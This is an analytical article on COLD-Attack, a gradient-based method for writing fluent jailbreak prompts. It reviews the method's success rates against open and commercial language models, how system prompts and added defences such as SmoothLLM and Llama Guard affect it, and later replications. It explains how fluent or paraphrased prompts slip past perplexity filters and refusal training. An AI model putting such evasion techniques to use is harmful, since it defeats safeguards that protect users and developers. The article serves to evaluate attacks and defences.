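|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 22 / 24 | 52 / 32 | 72 / 50 | 88 / 64 |
| Required words | 24 / 20 | 50 / 24 | 68 / 52 | 86 / 68 |
| Format, such as JSON | 8 / 10 | 44 / 28 | 74 / 46 | 86 / 72 |
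| Social media style | 6 / 10 | 42 / 44 | 66 / 44 | 80 / 68 |

Here COLD-Attack was more successful as well as more fluent. Its success rate was 36 to 42 points higher than GCG's, and its prompts had perplexities of 58 to 68, compared with 113 to 177 for AutoDAN-Zhu and over 1,800 for GCG. Replies to its prompts also followed the final instruction more often. On the other three models, COLD-Attack's ASR-G ranged from 84% to 100%.

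Whether COLD-Attack beats AutoDAN-Zhu depends on the measure. AutoDAN-Zhu has the higher ASR on three of the four instructions (94% to 80% on sentiment, for example), but COLD-Attack has the higher ASR-G on all four. COLD-Attack's ASR-G on sentiment (88%) is higher than its ASR (80%), so GPT-4 counted at least four replies as harmful even though they contained a listed refusal phrase.

Some of the success also comes from the extra instruction rather than the inserted text. Llama-2 complied with 4% of the plain requests, but 22% when the prompt also asked for a particular sentiment and 24% when it asked for particular words. This probably helps explain why COLD-Attack did better on Llama-2 here than with a simple continuation, where its ASR-G was 66%.

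### Variety and running time

Guo and colleagues also measured how varied the prompts are, using the share of word sequences that are not repeats. "The cat sat and the cat slept" contains six two-word sequences, of which five are distinct, so it scores 0.83. COLD-Attack's prompts scored between 0.79 and 0.96, depending on the target model, and AutoDAN-Zhu's between 0.43 and 0.58. AutoDAN-Liu's scored 0.12 on Vicuna and 0.16 on Guanaco, but 0.79 on Llama-2. Random gibberish would score very high, so the measure is only useful for comparing methods whose output is readable.

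COLD-Attack is also faster than GCG, mainly because it doesn't test candidate swaps. On one NVIDIA V100 data-centre graphics processor, it took about 20 minutes per request, compared with 3.23 hours for GCG. AutoDAN-Zhu took nearly six hours per request, while AutoDAN-Liu was about as fast as COLD-Attack.

The tenfold advantage over GCG may be somewhat overstated. The 3.23-hour figure is for a full-length search, and GCG typically stopped earlier on Vicuna, Guanaco and Mistral.

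### Fluency, stealthiness and controllability

Guo and colleagues describe COLD-Attack's prompts as fluent, stealthy and controllable, which are three different properties. A fluent prompt reads like ordinary language. Whether a prompt is stealthy depends on what is checked, so a GCG suffix can be stealthy if nobody checks for gibberish, while a well-written prompt isn't stealthy if the system checks what it asks for. Controllability means that testers get the kind of prompt they specified, which can conflict with the other two properties. For example, a prompt full of anxious words may match the tester's specification and still look odd.

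Guo and colleagues acknowledge that fluency does not guarantee stealthiness. Their paraphrasing and middle-placement attacks make the adversarial text harder to cut out, but neither is designed to hide the request. A continuation or an inserted passage leaves the request unchanged, and a paraphrase is meant to preserve its meaning. One published paraphrase changes only a few words and leaves the harmful request as explicit as the original. A perplexity filter would miss it, but a person or a classifier trained to recognise harmful requests would have a good chance of catching it. The similarity term even helps such a classifier, because a paraphrase that stays closer to the original request is easier to recognise.

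## What the success rates say about safety training

COLD-Attack's success rates appear to count against safety training, because they suggest that refusals depend on how someone words a request rather than on what it asks for. Developers had trained the models it attacked to refuse harmful requests, but COLD-Attack found ordinary-looking prompts that the models answered anyway. The paraphrases are the most direct evidence, since Llama-2 complied with 74% of them and with only 4% of the original requests.

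This argument depends on three assumptions, each only partly true: that the models had really learned to refuse, that the wording caused them to comply, and that deployed chatbots behave as the models did in the tests.

### Which models had learned to refuse

Vicuna and Guanaco complied with more than a quarter of the plain requests, so successful attacks on them are weak evidence about safety training. Llama-2's results are the most informative.

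Mistral refused plain requests as often as Llama-2, yet COLD-Attack's continuations succeeded on 90% of requests against Mistral and 66% against Llama-2. This suggests that a high refusal rate on plain requests is a poor predictor of how well a model will resist attack.

The attack succeeded somewhat less often on larger models. Between the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions, ASR-G fell from 86% to 60% for Vicuna, from 84% to 62% for Guanaco, and from 66% to 52% for Llama-2. With 50 requests per model, the drop for Llama-2 could be chance, but the other two are probably real.

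Llama-2 also kept refusing harmful requests that were paraphrased in ordinary ways, but not those whose paraphrases were found by a gradient search. That weakness matters a great deal if someone is attacking the model, and much less if a user just happens to phrase a harmful request differently.

### Eight prompts per request

COLD-Attack's published success rates are for the best of eight prompts per request, with GPT-4 choosing the best. If each prompt had an independent 20% chance of working, all eight would fail about 17% of the time (0.8^8), and the attack would succeed on about 83% of requests.

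If every request is equally hard, Llama-2's 66% could come from prompts that each work only 13% of the time. But if some requests are easy and others nearly impossible, the eight prompts for a request will mostly succeed or fail together, and the rate for a single prompt could be close to 66%.

Best-of-eight is a reasonable measure of whether a determined attacker gets through, because an attacker can also try eight prompts, but it is a poor measure of how often a single fluent prompt defeats the refusals. It also complicates the comparison with other methods, because GCG produced only one suffix per request, while AutoDAN-Zhu also got eight.

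Repeating a harmful request can get a model to comply even without an attack. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) compared 19 attacks, not including COLD-Attack, and 15 defences. As a baseline, it sent each of 100 plain harmful requests repeatedly and counted a success if any try worked. Vicuna complied with 58% of the requests within five tries, 83% within 15 and 98% within 80. COLD-Attack's 86% on Vicuna may therefore be only modestly better than sending the plain request eight times.

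On Llama-2, the success rate rose only from 4% after five tries to 7% after 15 and 9% after 80. The two studies used different requests and judges, so the comparison is rough, but repeated tries alone can't plausibly explain a 66% success rate on Llama-2, most of which must have come from the prompts themselves.

### System prompts

The main tests left out the system prompt, following an earlier study's setup. After the conference accepted the paper, GitHub users who had reproduced the work raised this with Guo and colleagues, who then ran new tests. The table shows ASR-G as a percentage, first without and then with each model's system prompt.

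| | Vicuna | Mistral | Llama-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| COLD-Attack | 86 → 88 | 90 → 64 | 66 → 38 |
| AutoDAN-Zhu | 84 → 56 | 84 → 20 | 68 → 18 |
| AutoDAN-Liu | 92 → 92 | not tested | 66 → 32 |

Adding a system prompt reduced COLD-Attack's successes on Llama-2 from 33 in 50 to 19. The system prompts for Llama-2 and Mistral include instructions to give safe answers. Vicuna's includes only instructions to give helpful, detailed and polite ones, which may be why it gave no protection against COLD-Attack. However, AutoDAN-Zhu's success rate on Vicuna fell by 28 percentage points with the prompt.

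When the system prompt was present, Mistral's ASR-G fell by 26 points, but its ASR rose from 92% to 98%. Counting refusal phrases alone, as ASR does, would not have revealed the drop. Mistral apparently gave more replies that avoided the listed phrases but weren't harmful.

Guo and colleagues suggest that a system prompt hurts COLD-Attack because the method pursues several goals at once. GCG minimises only the attack loss, and in their tests it drove that loss very low even with a system prompt. COLD-Attack's attack loss stayed much higher even without one, because the search also had to satisfy the fluency and lexical terms. Many of its prompts worked despite the higher loss, perhaps because the lexical term kept refusal phrases out of them, but fewer did so with a system prompt.

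This is plausible, and AutoDAN-Zhu's even larger losses fit it, since that method also trades attack strength for fluency. But it remains a conjecture. If it is correct, GCG's success rate should fall less than COLD-Attack's, and the new results don't include a success rate for GCG.

As a remedy, Guo and colleagues propose combining the two methods, using a decoding step that, like GCG's, lowers the loss on the real words. Lowering the loss on the soft prompt alone might not help, because the gain can disappear when the prompt is converted to text. They concede that system prompts "can potentially mitigate" the attack, but this understates the effect, since the attack lost 14 of its 33 successes.

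The results with system prompts are a better guide to how a deployed chatbot would have behaved, but they make it harder to measure the effect of safety training separately. A system prompt doesn't change the model's weights, and it works only because training taught the model to follow such instructions. The attack succeeded against Llama-2 66% of the time without a system prompt and 38% of the time with one. Even the lower rate is far above the 4% for plain requests.

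### Transfer to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

A search that uses one model's gradients might find quirks specific to that model, so Guo and colleagues sent the prompts they had found on the four open models to two commercial ones.

ASR-G was 16% to 32% on GPT-3.5, depending on which open model the prompts came from, and 30% to 36% on GPT-4. The plain requests succeeded 2% of the time on GPT-3.5 and 6% on GPT-4. COLD-Attack had no access to either model's weights, so models trained by different companies share at least some of the weakness.

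Most of COLD-Attack's prompts failed to transfer to other models, and AutoDAN-Liu did better. Its success rate on GPT-3.5 was 40% to 60%, while GCG's was 10% to 16%. Readable text may transfer better than gibberish because different models interpret it in similar ways.

COLD-Attack's results give mixed support to Zou and colleagues' suspicion that prompts found on Vicuna work especially well on GPT models. Of the models COLD-Attack used to find prompts, Vicuna produced the least successful ones against GPT-3.5 and the most successful against GPT-4, though with 50 requests these differences could easily be noise.

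### Defences outside the model

Attackers usually face other defences besides safety training, so Guo and colleagues also tested the continuation attack against several added defences. The table shows the remaining attack success rate (ASR), in per cent.

| | Vicuna | Guanaco | Mistral | Llama-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100 | 96 | 92 | 92 |
| OpenAI's moderation filter | 86 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
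| RAIN | 94 | 88 | 80 | 56 |
| SmoothLLM | 76 | 60 | 56 | 66 |
| Llama Guard | 42 | 38 | 32 | 40 |

SmoothLLM makes several copies of a prompt, changes random characters in each and takes a majority vote over the replies. This works well against GCG, whose suffixes stop working after small changes. A meaningful sentence is still clear after a few typos, as in "Wrjte a recipe for lasagne", and Guo and colleagues think this is why COLD-Attack did better against SmoothLLM than GCG did. RAIN has the model evaluate its own text as it writes and go back if the text looks harmful. It helped most on Llama-2, perhaps because a model with more safety training evaluates its own output better.

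Llama Guard, a version of Llama-2 fine-tuned to classify unsafe content, was the strongest defence. In this test it checked the models' replies. Suppose a chatbot must never give out lasagne recipes. There are endless fluent ways to ask for one, and a perplexity filter would let nearly all of them through. But a useful answer has to mention pasta sheets, sauce and an oven, so a classifier that checks the answer can recognise it however the question was worded. An attacker can make the prompt fluent, but the answer must still contain the harmful content they want.

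However, a filter that classifies text by its meaning can still fail. OpenAI's moderation filter does this, and it stopped very little. A classifier catches only the kinds of harm its training covers, and only when the text scores above its threshold.

The figures for Llama Guard probably understate its value, because the refusal-phrase count treats harmless replies as successful attacks, even though a good classifier should let them through. On Llama-2 without a defence, 46 replies contained no listed refusal phrase, but GPT-4 judged only 33 replies harmful, so at least 13 of the 46 were harmless by its standard. If Llama Guard passed all of these, only about seven of the 20 replies that got past it were real failures. Harmless replies can explain less of the result on Mistral. GPT-4 judged only five of Mistral's 50 replies harmless, so at least 11 of the 16 that got past Llama Guard were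 harmful, assuming that both counts cover the same replies.

Classifiers can also screen prompts before the model answers. Luo and Han tested such filters on Vicuna and GPT-3.5 against five attacks, at least three of which use readable text. A perplexity filter reduced the attacks' success rates by 19% on average, while individual classifiers reduced them by 54% to 80%. The perplexity filter also lowered the quality of answers to ordinary requests by 9%, while the smallest classifier, PromptGuard, lowered it by less than 1%.

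### Later tests of COLD-Attack

Other researchers have since run COLD-Attack on newer open models, with lower success rates. In *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (2025, revised 2026), Xiu, Yang and colleagues tested it on 100 AdvBench requests. It succeeded on 89% against Mistral, 51% against Vicuna, 35% against Llama-3 and 13% against Qwen2.5. Their automated judge was stricter than a check for refusal phrases, because it required a reply to be relevant, useful and coherent as well as harmful.

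They were also promoting a rival attack, and they ran COLD-Attack for 300 steps instead of the original 2,000. The shorter search may have lowered its success rate, although its result on Mistral is almost the same as the original 90%. The 13% on Qwen2.5 doesn't measure how safe that model is, because I-GCG, an improved version of GCG, succeeded on 47% of the same requests. A low success rate can mean that a model resists well or that the attack suits it badly, and results from a single attack aren't enough to determine which.

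Xiu and colleagues also repeated some of the defence tests on Llama-3. A perplexity filter reduced COLD-Attack's success rate from 35% to 26%, paraphrasing the prompt reduced it to 4%, and SmoothLLM reduced it to 1%. GCG's success rate against the perplexity filter was 0%. This independent test therefore supports the claim that COLD-Attack's prompts can get past perplexity filters.

The claim that COLD-Attack's prompts survive SmoothLLM did not hold up. In the original test, 56% to 76% of attacks still succeeded against SmoothLLM, but the test measured success by counting refusal phrases, and a model given a garbled prompt may reply irrelevantly without refusing. The shorter search may also have produced prompts that barely worked and so broke more easily. Either way, the original SmoothLLM figures are weak evidence that readable prompts are robust to small changes.

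A different group, led by Zhen Guo, ran a larger test in *MECHAUDIT-40* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2026). It covers 40 attacks on five newer open models, with 1,000 runs of COLD-Attack on each model. One classifier judged whether a reply was harmful, and another identified refusals. All figures in the table are percentages.

| | COLD-Attack success | COLD-Attack refusals | GCG success |
|---|---|---|---|
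| Qwen3-4B | 42.8 | 10.1 | 31.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 59.8 | 13.1 | 46.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 59.6 | 0.7 | 51.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 32.1 | 22.6 | 21.7 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 16.4 | 22.4 | 12.8 |
| Mean | 42.1 | 13.8 | 32.8 |

COLD-Attack did better than GCG on all five models, a stronger result than the near-tie in its original tests. But on average, roughly 44% of its runs ended in neither a harmful reply nor a refusal. Counting every non-refusal as a success would have put its success rate at around 86%, about twice the rate measured with the harm classifier.

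The models also differ in how much their results show about safety training. DeepSeek's model refused only 1.6% of prompts across all 40 attacks, so it resembles Vicuna, and COLD-Attack's high success rate against it is not surprising. GPT-OSS-20B is a harder target, and COLD-Attack succeeded on it less than a third as often as on Llama-3.2.

Attacks that need no gradients often did better than COLD-Attack. Five methods that reword the request or embed it in a story or a persuasive argument had mean success rates between 46% and 53%. One of them, DeepInception, had an ASR of 22% to 54% in COLD-Attack's original tests, compared with 92% to 100% for COLD-Attack. In *MECHAUDIT-40*, DeepInception scored slightly higher than COLD-Attack, at 46.1%. If these newer models have a general weakness to readable attacks, COLD-Attack isn't the best method for exposing it.

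### Safeguards on newer models

Defenders have also started using signals other than perplexity. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (Alshaalan and Rodrigues, 2026) describes a detector that tracks the model's uncertainty about the next token. It takes the system prompt as a baseline and keeps a running total of how far uncertainty rises above it during the user's message. The total falls back after a brief spike, so only a sustained rise triggers an alarm.

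On Llama-2, this detector ranked a random attack above a random benign prompt 88% of the time, compared with 46% for perplexity. Perplexity could hardly separate the two in this test, because Alshaalan and Rodrigues chose benign prompts with perplexities similar to those of fluent attacks. The five attack methods they used don't include COLD-Attack. The detector might catch a COLD-Attack continuation, since it looks for a change partway through a message, but a paraphrase has no point at which the adversarial text begins.

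The detector in *MECHAUDIT-40* uses the model's internal activations instead, and it was tested on COLD-Attack. It flagged an average of 78% of COLD-Attack's prompts without having trained on any of them, with rates from 64% on Llama-3.2 to 99% on GPT-OSS-20B. Its false-alarm rate averaged 0.7% across the 40 attacks. However, none of the attacks was designed to evade it, and early perplexity filters also worked very well until attackers started optimising for fluency.

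Commercial services can combine several safeguards. Luo and Han tested combinations of prompt filters, added safety instructions and reply filters on two small models from 2026, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The recommended combinations reduced the success rates of five attacks by 85% to 100%. Luo and Han left the most advanced proprietary models out of the study because the attacks had almost no success on them in pilot runs, even without added defences.

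That is a big change from the models of 2023, but it doesn't show that safety training has become robust. Outsiders who prompt a commercial service see only the final answer, so they can't tell whether a refusal came from the model's training, from a classifier that read the prompt or the reply, or from stricter filtering of an account the provider has flagged. Luo and Han suggest that future studies use testing programmes in which providers let researchers control the internal safety settings. Running the same attacks with the classifiers on and off would show how much of the resistance comes from training.
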